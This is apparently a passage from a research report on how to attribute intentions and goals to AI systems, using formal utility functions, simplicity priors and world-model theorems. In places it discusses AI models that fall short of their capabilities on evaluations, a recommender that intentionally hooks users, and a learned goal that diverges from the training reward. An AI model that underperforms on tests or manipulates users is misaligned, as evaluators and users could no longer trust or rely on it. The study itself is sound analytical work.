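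They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, and most did not make full use of their abilities. Every model took fewer measurements per block when the measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but measured each one only once before moving on. Models that scored well on one task tended to score well on the others. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped somewhat, but it still fell well short of what it could do.

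Everitt and colleagues note that they measured only how far the models pursued the goal in the prompt. Developers may also have trained the models to keep their answers short or to finish quickly, which would give them a reason to stop measuring. This shows a drawback of leaving actions out of the utility function, because a preference for less work is a preference about one's own actions. Many real agents have such a preference, as does the student in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's example, who loses 1 unit of utility by studying. We could add a variable for effort to capture this preference, but that variable would be a record of the action.

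The prompt can also leave out something that influences the model, such as the useless key in Arghal and colleagues' grids. In another set of grids, the model picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of the moves that took it off the shortest route were towards the key. A list based on the prompt would contain only the goal square, so an assessor using it would have to treat these detours as mistakes.

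When people disagree about what a system might care about, they can put every disputed outcome on the list and ask which intentions follow from all the utility functions that fit. This method is useless if the action-matching utility is allowed, because that function always fits. If actions and their records are excluded, the method sometimes gives an answer. It does not determine which of the two outcomes Bob intended, because U = I and U = C both fit, but every utility function that makes burning uniquely optimal implies that he intended at least one of them.

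Restricting the utility function works better for the recommender. If utility can depend on whether the user watches and whether the user gets hooked, but not on the user's preference or the content, three of the nine policies can be uniquely optimal: always matching the preference, always showing addictive content, and always showing what the user does not want. For the manipulative policy to be uniquely optimal, the utility function must rank a hooked viewer above one who watches without getting hooked. Under every such function, the system intends to hook both kinds of user when its policy is compared with the helpful one.

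That conclusion depends on requiring the policy to be uniquely optimal. A system that cares only about watch time has no reason to prefer addictive content to matching the user's preference, and it may have ended up with addictive content by chance. The requirement would then exclude the system's actual utility function.

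## Preferring simple utility functions

MacDermott and colleagues also suggest penalizing complex utility functions to deal with those that overfit a policy. An assessor may then consider any utility function, even one that depends on the system's own actions, but a function that amounts to a copy of the policy is penalized because it takes so long to write down.

### Dennett's lectern

The idea comes from Dennett's account of when it makes sense to explain behaviour by beliefs and desires. To take the intentional stance towards something, we treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want, and predict that it will act accordingly. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) considers whether this would work for the lectern in Dennett's lecture room. We could say that the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilized world and wants above all to stay there. A rational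 agent with that belief and desire would stay put, as the lectern does, so if being predictable in this way is enough for having desires, then everything has them.

Dennett answers that the lectern's supposed desire doesn't help us predict what it will do, because we already knew that it would do nothing and chose the belief and the desire to fit. Assuming that a chess opponent wants to win does help, because it leaves perhaps half a dozen moves worth considering out of the many that are usually legal. Action-matching utility is like the lectern's desire, because we have to know the whole policy before we can write down the function.

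*Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) makes the criterion more precise. A picture made of 900 black or white dots takes 900 bits to send dot by dot. If the picture consists of regular bars with a few stray dots, we can send a shorter message that describes the bars and lists the exceptions. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot list. Naming the picture "F" and sending only the letter doesn't get around this, because the receiver would need a name for every possible picture, and there are so many that the names would be 900 bits long. In the same way, "do whatever policy F does" is a short description only for someone who already has a copy of policy F.

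### Counting bits

The usual measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity. The complexity K(x) of an object x is the length in bits of the shortest program, in some fixed programming language, that outputs x. A simplicity prior gives each utility function U a weight of 2^−K(U) before we look at any behaviour, so each extra bit of complexity halves the weight.

Suppose a system receives ten yes/no inputs and gives a yes/no answer. There are 2^10 = 1,024 possible combinations of inputs, so its policy is a table with 1,024 rows and takes 1,024 bits to write out. Hardly any tables of this size can be compressed much. There are 2^1,024 of them and fewer than 2^1,014 programs shorter than 1,014 bits, so fewer than one table in a thousand has a description that saves more than ten bits.

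The action-matching utility for such a policy contains the whole table, plus a few instructions for comparing the answer with the right row, so its length is about 1,024 bits plus a constant. It cannot be much shorter, because we could recover the table from the utility function by checking which answer it rewards for each input.

Now suppose that a system's answers also serve an ordinary goal. The inputs might be ten sensor readings, for example, and the answers might open or close a valve in the way that best keeps a boiler below its maximum pressure. Let the description of this goal take 30 bits, an illustrative figure. If both utility functions make the policy uniquely optimal, the prior odds in favour of the ordinary goal are

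2^−30 / 2^−1,024 = 2^994 ≈ 10^299

and the constant would make them slightly higher still.

A constant utility function takes even fewer than 30 bits to describe, but it doesn't help predict anything. If every answer is equally good, each has a probability of one half, and we still need 1,024 bits to specify what the system does.

| Utility function | Bits to describe it | Further bits to specify the behaviour | Total |
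|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | About 0 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| Action-matching | 1,024 | 0 | 1,024 |
| Boiler pressure | 30 | 0 | 30 |

For an arbitrary table, the only utility functions available are the constant and action-matching ones. Neither gives a shorter description of the table than listing its answers, so we have no reason to attribute a goal to it. The case for attributing a goal to the lectern is even weaker. The lectern can do only one thing, so its behaviour takes no bits to specify, and attributing any desire to it makes the description longer.

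### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn Dennett's criterion into a calculation. We can describe any system either as a device, by a rule that maps its inputs to its outputs, or as an agent, by a goal that it pursues. The assessor begins by giving each kind of description a probability of one half. M_d is the probability of the observed actions averaged over all the device rules under consideration, and M_g is the same average over all the goals. By Bayes' rule,

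P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_d + M_g)

Agents may make mistakes. Each agent takes a best action with some fixed probability and otherwise picks another action. The average covers all values of that probability.

The thermostat is a borderline case, because its description as a device ("start heating if the temperature is below the setting") is about as short as its description as an agent ("keep the temperature close to the setting"). A falling stone is easier to describe as a device, because the goal of reaching the ground would not explain why it falls along a parabola. The policy network of the Go program AlphaGo is easier to describe as an agent. Its mechanical description is a huge list of apparently arbitrary weights, but the goal of winning at Go is simple to state.

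The network in this last case picks its moves without looking ahead. The method would give the same result for a lookup table that stored the same moves. It therefore distinguishes policies that serve a simple goal from those that don't, whether or not the system computes the consequences of its actions.

Orseau and colleagues tested the method in a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. They steered an object along various paths and calculated how well each path fitted a description of the object as a device or as an agent. A device chose its direction from its last move and whatever was in front of it, which allows about 10^14 rules. An agent wanted to reach one of the four balloons. The scores below are negative natural logarithms of probabilities, so lower is better, and a difference of 1 means one description makes the path 2.7 times as likely as the other.

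| Path | Device | Agent | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Takes 66 steps to the blue balloon when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Changes from one balloon to another on the way | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
| Moves at random | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device, narrowly |

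The odds are about 940 to 1 that the magenta balloon is an agent. The object that moved at random has a 92% probability of being a device, although neither the agent nor the device description fits it well.

These verdicts are sensible, but they depend on the list of goals and on whether an agent's goal can change. The object that changed balloons counts as an agent only because Orseau and colleagues allowed goals to change. When each agent had to keep a single goal, the agent score rose to 92.1 and the device description scored better. The wall-follower might have wanted to avoid walls, but that goal was not on the list. Action-matching utilities were not on the list either, so the experiments do not test whether simplicity can exclude them.

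The paper also discusses how to allow every computable rule and goal. If the prior depends only on length, we can rewrite any agent as a device by adding a fixed-length program that works out the best action, so describing a system as an agent can never save more than a fixed number of bits. An alternative, the speed prior, also penalizes computing time. Orseau and colleagues remark that "everything may look like an agent" under this prior, because it penalizes the computation devices do but not the planning agents do. They suggest compensating by doubling the penalty for the length of a goal. The boiler goal would then count as 60 bits and the action-matching utility as about 2,048, twice as many as the table. This works in the example, but the only justification for the factor of two is that it gives a better result.

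### How many policies would serve the goal as well?

Oesterheld (2015), in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, uses similar reasoning to work out what an object in a simulated physical world prefers:

P(u | object) = P(object | u) × P(u) / P(object)

Here P(u) is a simplicity prior, which assigns lower probability to utility functions tailored to the object. P(object | u) is the probability that a roughly rational chooser who wanted to maximize u would have picked this object. This probability is low if many other objects would serve u equally well. For example, entropy increases almost everywhere, so an increase around some object is poor evidence that the object prefers higher entropy.

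The manipulative recommender's policy ties with three others for watch time, so a chooser who wanted watch time and picked at random among the best policies would choose it with probability ¼. Under action-matching utility the probability is 1, a two-bit advantage. Specifying one policy out of nine takes log₂ 9, or about 3.2 bits, plus the instructions for matching. The penalty for copying such a small policy is therefore slight, and whether watch time scores higher depends on how briefly we can describe it. Oesterheld admits that the priors are ultimately subjective, and that in a purely physical world there are no "true intentions" to discover.

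Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, don't look for a single best utility function. They ask how much more likely we are to get a policy by drawing a reward function at random and finding a near-optimal policy for it than by drawing a policy at random:

G(π) = P(π | random reward) / P(π | random policy)

In the two-state system discussed earlier, if we draw a random reward for each state and take the optimal policy, it will settle in state 0 half the time and in state 1 the other half. If we instead draw one of the four policies directly, each has probability ¼. The two settling policies therefore score 2, while always switching and always staying put score 0. A policy's score depends on what share of reward functions favour it, so finding one that fits does little to raise the score.

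Xu and Rivera also use sparse reward functions, which are simple in the sense that they reward only a few states or transitions. They cannot calculate the ratio directly in large systems, so they train classifiers to estimate it. In one experiment, they generated 10,000 small environments, half with optimal policies and half with random ones. The most useful clue for telling the two kinds of policy apart was whether the policy stayed in the same state, which optimal policies did less often. In another experiment, they fine-tuned the language model LLaMA-2-7B on mathematics problems, with a training signal from either one random token (roughly a word) in each text or every token. A classifier trained to distinguish these models by their internal activity also put models trained on a second set of problems in the right order, including some trained on ten tokens per text.

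This shows that a model's activity contains information about how it was trained. It is weaker evidence about goals, since a model that gets feedback on one word per text doesn't necessarily have fewer goals than one that gets it on every word. The score also doesn't show what the model's goal is.

### Armstrong and Mindermann's objection

The odds of 10^299 depend on writing out the boiler policy in full as a table. But if a 30-bit goal produces the policy, the action-matching utility can replace the table with a much shorter description, "the answers that best serve this goal". It then needs only the 30 bits, a program that works out the best answers and an instruction to match them, so the ordinary goal loses most of its advantage.

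*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) generalizes this argument. It explains a policy π using a reward function R, which represents what the agent wants, and a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy and includes all the agent's biases and mistakes. A pair fits if p(R) = π. Every reward function belongs to some pair that fits, because the planner may ignore the reward and always produce π. The three degenerate pairs below are especially easy to construct, and each is shown with what it would imply about Bob.

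| Planner | Reward | Bob's fire |
|---|---|---|
| Always produces π | 0 for everything | He wants nothing and burns the garage by reflex |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for following π, otherwise 0 | He wants only to burn the garage |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for following π, otherwise 0 | He wants not to burn it and always does the opposite of what he wants |

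Any pair that fits, including the true one, contains enough information to produce π, so it cannot be much shorter than the shortest description of π. Each degenerate pair consists of that description and a few extra instructions, so it is close to the minimum length. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that this holds in any programming language that can express the extra instructions briefly. They also prove that reversing both the planner and the reward gives a pair of about the same length. Preferring the simpler pair therefore can't distinguish a Bob who wants money and is good at getting it from one who wants to be poor and is perfectly bad at becoming poor.

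Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without a proof, that a realistic account of a human is longer than the degenerate pairs. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A realistic planner would have to specify the size of this bias in each case. But the policy already contains these effects, so the extra length comes only from classifying them as mistakes or preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people disagree about this, both between and within cultures, but it is unclear how many bits this classification adds.

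Other measures of complexity do not avoid the problem. Penalizing computing time makes little difference, because the degenerate pairs can run almost as fast as the policy itself. If we limit only the complexity of the reward, a reward of zero still passes, and if we limit only the complexity of the planner, the action-matching reward passes. Requiring the two to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs in the table, but an assessor could then explain the behaviour by reflex in half of the situations and by action-matching in the other half. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we need "normative assumptions" about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that we cannot learn these from behaviour alone.

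The two definitions of intention already include one such assumption, that the agent maximizes expected utility. This excludes the Bob who acts by reflex and the Bob who always does the opposite of what he wants, but not the Bob who wants only to burn his garage. The assumption also has the drawback of ruling out ordinary mistakes, such as burning down a garage after misjudging what the insurer will pay.

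One could also reply that being close to the minimum is not enough. A difference of 20 bits is trivial in a long program, but under a simplicity prior it makes the shorter program about a million times more likely. If the boiler controller works out which answer best serves its goal, its true description should be shorter than the action-matching one, which adds an instruction to match. This reply is fair for simple, rational systems, but a difference this small may depend on the programming language.

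### The choice of language

Translating a program into another language lengthens it by at most the length of a translator, which is the same for every program but can be arbitrarily large. Armstrong and Mindermann note that someone could design a language in which a favoured explanation is the single symbol "0" and every other explanation is extremely long.

This matters less when the competing explanations make different predictions, since enough evidence will outweigh any fixed advantage. But the advantage is permanent if they predict exactly the same behaviour, as U = I and U = C do for Bob.

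In 1983 the philosopher David Lewis gave a reason to prefer some languages to others. He held that some properties are more natural than others, because the things that share them really resemble one another, and that interpreters should presume people's desires concern fairly natural properties. For example, we should presume that someone wants a long life rather than that he wants a long life unless he was born on a Monday, in which case he wants to live for an even number of weeks. If the basic words of our language had to name natural properties, an assessor could not shorten the description of an artificial utility function by inventing a word for it.

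Naturalness is less helpful in the garage example. For Lewis, the most natural properties are those of fundamental physics. A definition of an insurance payment in those terms would be very long, since it would have to cover contracts, banks and money. A definition of a burnt-out car might well be shorter. Taken literally, the proposal would then favour the spiteful Bob. To avoid this result, someone would have to choose a vocabulary closer to everyday human concerns.

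### Goals that are easy to state and hard to achieve

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of intelligent agents, has proposed a definition of goal-directed intelligence that deals with action-matching utility in another way. Her measure compares the complexity of the goal with the complexity of achieving it. Roughly, a policy's score is

complexity of the simplest policy that does at least as well − complexity of the utility function − complexity of the agent's beliefs

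for whichever utility function and beliefs make this highest. Under action-matching utility, only the policy itself does as well, and the utility function is about as complex as the policy. The score is therefore about zero. An assessor can still write the function down, but it gives the system no credit for having a goal.

A high score requires a goal that is easy to state and hard to achieve. If complexity meant only program length, no finite problem would produce a high score, because "do whatever best serves this goal" is a short description of the best policy. One version of Kosoy's definition therefore also counts computing time and memory toward complexity, and treats a search through every combination of n bits as adding about as much complexity as storing n bits. In chess, for example, the definition of checkmate is short, but any policy that plays well needs a great deal of searching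 or stored knowledge.

A thermostat would score about zero, and so would Bob in the garage model, because their policies are as simple as their goals. Kosoy's definition is thus a plausible measure of intelligence but too strict as a test of whether an agent has a goal at all, because people often intend to do easy things.

Even a high score would not determine the agent's utility function. In the discussion of *The learning theoretic agenda status 2023*, Kosoy agrees that the version based only on program length is a toy model, and concedes that a conjecture about the uniqueness of the utility function is false as stated. If we change an agent's utility function to be zero after some action the agent never takes, the agent's policy will still be optimal. The definitions of intention are sensitive to this kind of change, because Bob's intentions depend on the value of worlds he cannot reach.

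### Two short motives for one fire

Three of the five utility functions we considered for Bob, U = I, U = C and U = D, are equally short because each names one variable. Simplicity counts slightly against I + C and I − ½C, although people often do have mixed motives. It does not exclude even the action-matching utility U = D, because Bob's policy is a single decision, which a utility function can copy with almost no added complexity. If we also exclude his own actions from the utility function, the money and the car are left.

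Bob would burn the garage with either of these motives, so the fire does not change the odds between them. A prior based on simplicity makes those odds even. "Money" is shorter in English than "the destruction of Alice's car", but no court would treat that as evidence of Bob's motive.

Knowledge of what people usually want is more useful. Dennett suggests that we start by attributing basic desires, such as those for survival, food and comfort, which need no further explanation. Wanting money needs no special explanation either, because money helps to satisfy most of these desires. Bizarre or harmful desires do need one, such as a feud if someone wants to wreck a neighbour's car.

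Suppose that one person in 1,000 in Bob's position would burn the garage for the money, and one in 100,000 would do it to destroy the car. The odds are then 100 to 1 that he did it for the money. If we learn of a feud that makes the spiteful motive a hundred times more common, the odds become even. Both conclusions depend on how common each motive is, which we could in principle check, and not on how long the motives take to describe. With a trained network, we usually have no comparable population to check. We may know what its training rewarded, but it may have learned a different goal, as the CoinRun agent did when it was rewarded for reaching the coin and learned to go to the end of the level.

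In *Real Patterns*, Dennett imagines two observers who interpret the same woman differently. Both interpretations are compact and predict her behaviour reliably, though they disagree about some of her decisions and each is sometimes wrong. He thinks there may be no further fact that makes one of them the correct account of what she believes and wants. In *True Believers* he calls such cases "practically negligible" for human beings, whose behaviour is so varied that rival interpretations rarely predict it equally well. The problem is more serious for systems that do only a few things, and for any system if the assessor models only one of its decisions.

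Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player whose motive is similarly ambiguous. Only one unlikely pair of cards could beat her hand, but her opponent has been betting confidently. She must call or fold, and she calls. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to her opponent, want to flatter him by losing, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the winning cards. They write a short program for each motive. The programs are almost identical, except that the first estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half, while the second estimates it from her opponent's behaviour and calls if it is below one half.

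Neither program is simpler than the other. Reading the one the poker player actually follows would show what she wants, provided we could be sure that the part labelled as an estimate from the cards really was one. Unlike the two versions of Bob, the two versions of the player also have different beliefs, since one expects to win the hand and the other expects to lose it. An assessor therefore has to attribute beliefs and goals to her together, as *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) does for systems in general.

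## Requiring that the agent have a model of the world

Under both definitions, what an agent intends depends on its subjective model, which is its own causal model of the world. An assessor therefore has to supply this model as well as a utility function. This could be an advantage, because if only systems with a model can have intentions, an assessor can no longer attribute intentions to every system that has a policy. A lookup table, for example, does not seem to have a model of anything.

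### Louis and his uncle

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner credit the philosopher Roderick Chisholm with the story of Louis, who sets out to murder his uncle and accidentally runs him over on the way. Some illustrative numbers show how much the verdict depends on the model. Suppose the uncle's death would add 10 to Louis's utility, running over a pedestrian would subtract 5, and steering away, which Louis could still have done, would be worth 0.

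In an accurate model of the world, the pedestrian is Louis's uncle, so running him over is worth 5. If the uncle were certain to die anyway, steering away would be worth 10. Under this model, Louis intends to kill his uncle by running over the pedestrian. In Louis's own model, however, they are two different people. Running over the pedestrian is worth −5, and steering away is better even if no outcome is guaranteed, so Louis doesn't intend any outcome by running over the pedestrian.

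Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner let Louis be unsure who the pedestrian is. If he thinks the pedestrian is his uncle with probability p, running the pedestrian over is worth 10p − 5, which is better than steering away only if p is above one half. If p is 0.001, it is worth −4.99. If Louis had recognised his uncle's coat and put p at 0.9, it would be worth 4, and he would count as intending the death. His desires are the same in both cases, so the difference in intent comes only from what he believes.

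Bob's beliefs matter in the same way. If he thinks Alice has parked her car in another street, no utility function makes him intend to destroy the car, because in his model the fire does not affect it.

The constructions still work when the agent has a fixed and accurate model of the world. In all five readings of Bob's fire, he had the same correct model of the garage, and only his values differed. The requirement can restrict an assessor only if some systems have no model, or if there is a fact about which model a system has.

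### A timer that wants the sun to rise

Suppose first that the assessor may attribute any model that fits the system's behaviour. A timer switches on a lamp at six every morning, and soon afterwards the sun rises. The sun would rise without the lamp, so by Corollary 8 the timer cannot intend the sunrise if its model is accurate. But the corollary applies to the agent's own model, so the assessor can say that the timer wants the sun to rise and believes that switching on the lamp causes this.

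In this model, switching on the lamp is worth 1 and leaving it off is worth 0. If the sunrise were guaranteed, leaving the lamp off would also be worth 1. The timer therefore meets every condition for intentionally causing the sunrise.

Letting the assessor choose the agent's model therefore makes the problem worse. With a fixed model, an assessor could make an outcome count as intended only if the agent's decision affected it in some possible setting. An assessor who also chooses the model can draw an arrow from the decision to any outcome. The formal definition of a causal model forbids loops but allows arrows that run backward in time, such as one from a lamp this morning to the weather last week.

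The assessor can attribute such a belief to the timer even where evidence would refute it. In northern Norway the sun does not rise for weeks in midwinter, and a person who thought that lamps brought the sunrise would soon have doubts. The timer would keep switching on the lamp, but because it has no sensors, the assessor can say it never found out that the sun had not risen.

### Every system has a reading

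McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, prove that readings of this kind are always available. They consider any system that receives inputs and produces outputs step by step, and describe it only by its behaviour. A reading of the system is an imagined environment that may produce a signal called success at any step. The environment represents what the system believes, and the signal represents what it wants. The reading fits if no other policy is more likely to achieve success at least once. Whether it fits does not depend on the real environment.

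Every system has some reading that fits, though it may be trivial, such as one in which success is impossible whatever the system does. A stricter requirement is that the reading make the system's policy the only optimal one. McGregor and colleagues prove that such a reading exists exactly when the policy is deterministic. A random policy is never the only optimal one, again because at least one of the policies it mixes does at least as well.

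For deterministic policies, they construct an environment that sends random inputs and gives the system a ¾ probability of success at each step for as long as it does what its policy prescribes. After any other action, the system enters a "doom" environment, in which success never occurs. A system that always follows the policy is certain to succeed eventually. If the lamp timer first departs from its policy at the third step, it has had three chances of success by then, and it fails with probability (¼)³ = 1/64. The policy is therefore uniquely optimal.

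Earlier constructions left ties between policies that differed only after observations of probability zero. This construction has no such ties because the inputs are random, so every possible input has a positive probability. The assessor chooses the system's beliefs and can therefore make it regard every observation as possible.

The construction resembles action-matching utility, except that the system values following its policy only because it believes something else depends on it. The assessor can choose what that something is. If the assessor defines success as the sunrise, the result is a more elaborate version of the timer story.

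*Formalising the intentional stance 1*, the companion paper for cognitive scientists, calls this result "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'". Any deterministic system is uniquely optimal for some combination of goal and beliefs, so we cannot recognise agents by a special feature of their behaviour alone. The result doesn't refute methods such as Orseau and colleagues', which give each description a prior probability before the behaviour is observed, but it shows that such methods need the prior.

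Requiring the attributed beliefs to respond to evidence does not help much either. McGregor and colleagues prove that if a reading fits a system now, an updated version of it will fit after the next input and output. The update follows Bayes' rule, but the system must also assume that it has not succeeded yet. Suppose there is a 90% chance that it has already succeeded and action A would bring a second success, and a 10% chance that it has not succeeded and needs action B. Because only one success counts, it should choose B, as if it were certain that it had not yet succeeded.

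The companion paper acknowledges that the framework lacks a crucial part of Dennett's account, which is that the intentional stance is much more productive for some systems than for others. The framework determines which interpretations of a system are consistent, but not which are better. McGregor and colleagues doubt that it is often useful, if ever, to explain a real agent's behaviour by saying it believes it will fail unless it acts exactly as it does.

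They suspect that the answer involves limits on memory and computation. In one example, a driver wants to take the second of many identical exits but cannot remember whether he has passed any. If he always turns off or never turns off, he will fail. If he tosses a coin at each exit, he succeeds one time in four, which is the best that a driver without memory can do. So when we compare a system only with others that have the same limits, a random policy can be uniquely optimal after all. This changes which policies a reading can single out, but does not yet establish which reading is correct.

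Another limitation is that attributing a belief to a system in this framework means only that the system behaves consistently with the belief, not that it reasons about anything. For example, someone who believes that a jar holds seven biscuits may act consistently with the square of that number being 49 without ever having thought about it.

### Beliefs tied to internal states

*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (Biehl and Virgo, 2022) also considers the system's internal states. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a problem in which an agent acts step by step without seeing the full state of the world. The interpretation assigns each internal state of the system a belief about the hidden state of the world. When an input moves the system to a new internal state, the belief assigned to that state must be the previous belief updated on the input by Bayes' rule.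 The system's output must also be the best action given its belief.

In their example, the machine's internal state is a number between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the probability that the world is in the first of two hidden states. The machine takes action 1 if the number is below 0.1188 and action 2 otherwise. If the number is 0.5, an input of 1 changes it to 0.648 and an input of 2 changes it to 0.12. Bayes' rule gives exactly these probabilities for the POMDP in the interpretation. A second input of 2 lowers the number from 0.12 to 0.105, so the machine switches to action 1.

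This requirement excludes some beliefs that the system cannot store. Suppose a recommender receives signals about the user's taste that are right 80% of the time, and stores only the latest one. After two signals for comedy, Bayes' rule gives a probability of 0.94 that the user prefers comedy. After one for drama and then one for comedy, it gives 0.5. The recommender's internal state is the same in both cases, so we cannot say it has taken all the evidence into account.

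However, contrived interpretations can still meet Biehl and Virgo's conditions. Any deterministic machine can be interpreted as acting in an imagined world where the hidden state is a copy of the machine's own internal state, inputs arrive at random, and the reward is 1 whenever the machine does what it in fact does in that state. The machine's belief about the hidden state is then always correct, and its action is always uniquely best. This construction, which is not in their paper, again uses action-matching utility.

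The lamp timer also passes, because we can interpret its dial position just before six as the belief that it is still dark, and its position just after the lamp comes on as the belief that the sun has risen. Biehl and Virgo require beliefs to be consistent, not correct. They even allow an interpretation in which a machine without outputs influences the world, although its actions then exist only in the interpretation.

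### Block's conversation machine

A stricter requirement is that the system actually contain a model of the world, meaning that it represents what would follow from each of its options and uses this representation to choose between them. A recommender that is a plain lookup table does not meet this requirement. Its two rows list what to show each kind of user, but contain nothing about what users would do if they saw something else.

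The best-known argument for looking inside a system is in the philosopher Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). Block imagined a machine that stores every sensible typed conversation of a certain length. Each time someone types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the exchange so far and prints the next line. The machine could pass for an intelligent person, but Block thought it had the intelligence of a toaster. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it. If he is right, the same should hold for intention. The machine could print the lies a swindler would tell without any understanding of their purpose.

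A behaviourist can reply that nobody could build this machine. With only ten sensible choices for each of 100 words, the list would contain 10^100 conversations, while the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. Any real machine that conversed equally well would need a more efficient way to work out what to say, and perhaps intelligence is nothing more than that. On this view, we learn little about real machines from our reactions to a machine that nobody could build. Block accepted that the machine was not feasible, but he held that a purely behavioural definition of intelligence is refuted if the machine is conceivable.

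The reply is less persuasive for the examples in this report, because their tables are tiny. Anyone could build a recommender with a two-row table that behaves exactly like one that predicts what users will do, so behaviour cannot show whether such a simple system has a model. Behaviour is better evidence of a model when a system copes with far more situations than it could have stored, and two recent theorems make this idea precise.

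### What competent behaviour reveals about a model

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, study agents that still choose well after their environment changes, if they know what changed. They prove that one can reconstruct the causal graph and the probabilities of everything that affects an agent's utility from its optimal policies under a large enough set of changes. If the agent is only nearly optimal, the reconstruction is approximate and may miss weak causal links, but the errors shrink as the agent improves. The theorem holds for almost all environments in which the best policy depends on what the environment is like.

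The proof works by finding the points at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose that an agent gets 1 if it carries an umbrella in the rain or leaves it at home in dry weather, and 0 otherwise. We make it rain with probability q and otherwise leave the weather alone, and the agent knows this. If the agent starts carrying the umbrella when q reaches 0.375, the overall chance of rain at that point must be one half. The natural chance of rain, p, therefore satisfies 0.375 + 0.625p = 0.5, so p = 0.2.

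This calculation uses the agent's utility function, which Richens and Everitt's theorem assumes is known. If the agent disliked umbrellas and carried one only when rain was at least 60% likely, the same switching point would imply that p = 0.36. In this simple case, we could find the agent's threshold by forcing the weather to be either wet or dry, so that the natural chance of rain no longer mattered.

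Another assumption, which matters even more for intention, is that the agent's decision does not affect anything that in turn affects its utility, just as carrying an umbrella does not affect the weather. But under Ward and colleagues' definition, an intended outcome must lie on a directed path from the decision to utility. So the theorem covers only tasks in which the agent has no ordinary outcome to intend, which excludes the example of Bob's garage.

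Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to other tasks, since they made this assumption mainly to simplify the proofs. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper, *Agents robust to distribution shifts learn causal world models even under mediation*, so the assumption may no longer be necessary.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider agents whose actions do change the world. The agent sees the full state of a finite environment, in which it can get from any state to any other and the probabilities do not change over time. It receives goals that may consist of up to n steps, and for each of them its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. The theorem states that its policy then determines the probability P of every transition in the environment, with an error of at most

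√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For a transition with probability one half and an agent with δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.105 if the agent can handle goals of 51 steps and at most 0.033 if it can handle goals of 501 steps.

The method is to offer the agent a choice between two incompatible goals and see which it pursues. For example, the agent might have to predict either that a machine will jam at most k times in 100 runs or that it will jam more often. A competent agent picks the more likely option, so the value of k at which its choice changes shows roughly how often the machine jams.

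Richens and colleagues tested a version of this method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The average error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agent learned to handle longer goals, even though the agent failed completely at some goals, which the theorem's assumptions rule out. They also proved that an agent that is optimal only for immediate results need not have learned any of the transition probabilities. A recommender that makes one choice and is judged by the next click could therefore be optimal without a model.

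These theorems are good evidence that broadly capable systems have learned how their environment works. They are weaker evidence about intention, for several reasons.

A policy can contain information that the system never uses to compare its options. Richens and colleagues say they prove that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent plans with it. A giant table listing the right action for every goal and every history would satisfy their theorem as well as a planner would, and so would a suitably extended version of Block's machine.

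The method also recovers the real environment, whereas intention depends on what the agent believes. Louis's model is wrong, and his mistake clears him. Richens and colleagues show that the same procedure recovers an agent's subjective model if the agent does well according to that model. But this assumes that the agent has a model.

Even an accurate model of what each action leads to may not settle what the agent intends. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent can be optimal for every goal without knowing which of two simultaneous events causes the other. Suppose Bob knows that burning the garage brings both the money and the destruction of the car. He may believe that the insurer pays because of the fire, or that it pays only because its inspector sees the wrecked car. Both models make the same predictions about burning and not burning. But if Bob wants the money and has the second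 model, he intends to destroy the car as a means of getting paid, because he would get the money without a fire if the car were guaranteed to be destroyed. With the first model, the car's destruction is a side effect.

### Recovering beliefs and preferences together

Richens and colleagues take the goal as given, as Richens and Everitt do with utility. This is less of a problem when the goals are instructions, because we can see them and measure how well the agent carries them out. But it means we cannot use the theorem to work out what an agent wants when nobody has told it what to do.

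*Subjective Causality* (Halpern and Piermont, 2024) starts from someone's preferences among interventions, without assuming a model or a utility function. The interventions can be conditional, such as "if the interest rate is 5%, borrow a million dollars". If the preferences satisfy certain axioms, there is a causal model, a probability distribution over settings and a utility function that together account for all of them. Halpern and Piermont also work out when the causal model is unique. Unlike the readings in McGregor and colleagues' framework, this representation does not exist for every set of preferences, so observed preferences can refute the claim that someone has a causal model.

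| Approach | What we need | What we can work out |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Model and goal | Policy |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | Policy and model | Goal |
| World-model theorems | Policies and goal | Model |
| Reading behaviour alone | Policy | Many combinations of goal and model |
| Subjective causality | Preferences over interventions | Model, probabilities and utility |

The last approach succeeds because it starts with much more information. Bob's fire shows only that he prefers burning the garage to leaving it alone. Halpern and Piermont would also want to know whether he would rather have the insurer pay without a fire or have Alice's car destroyed without one, because his answer would show whether he is greedy or spiteful.

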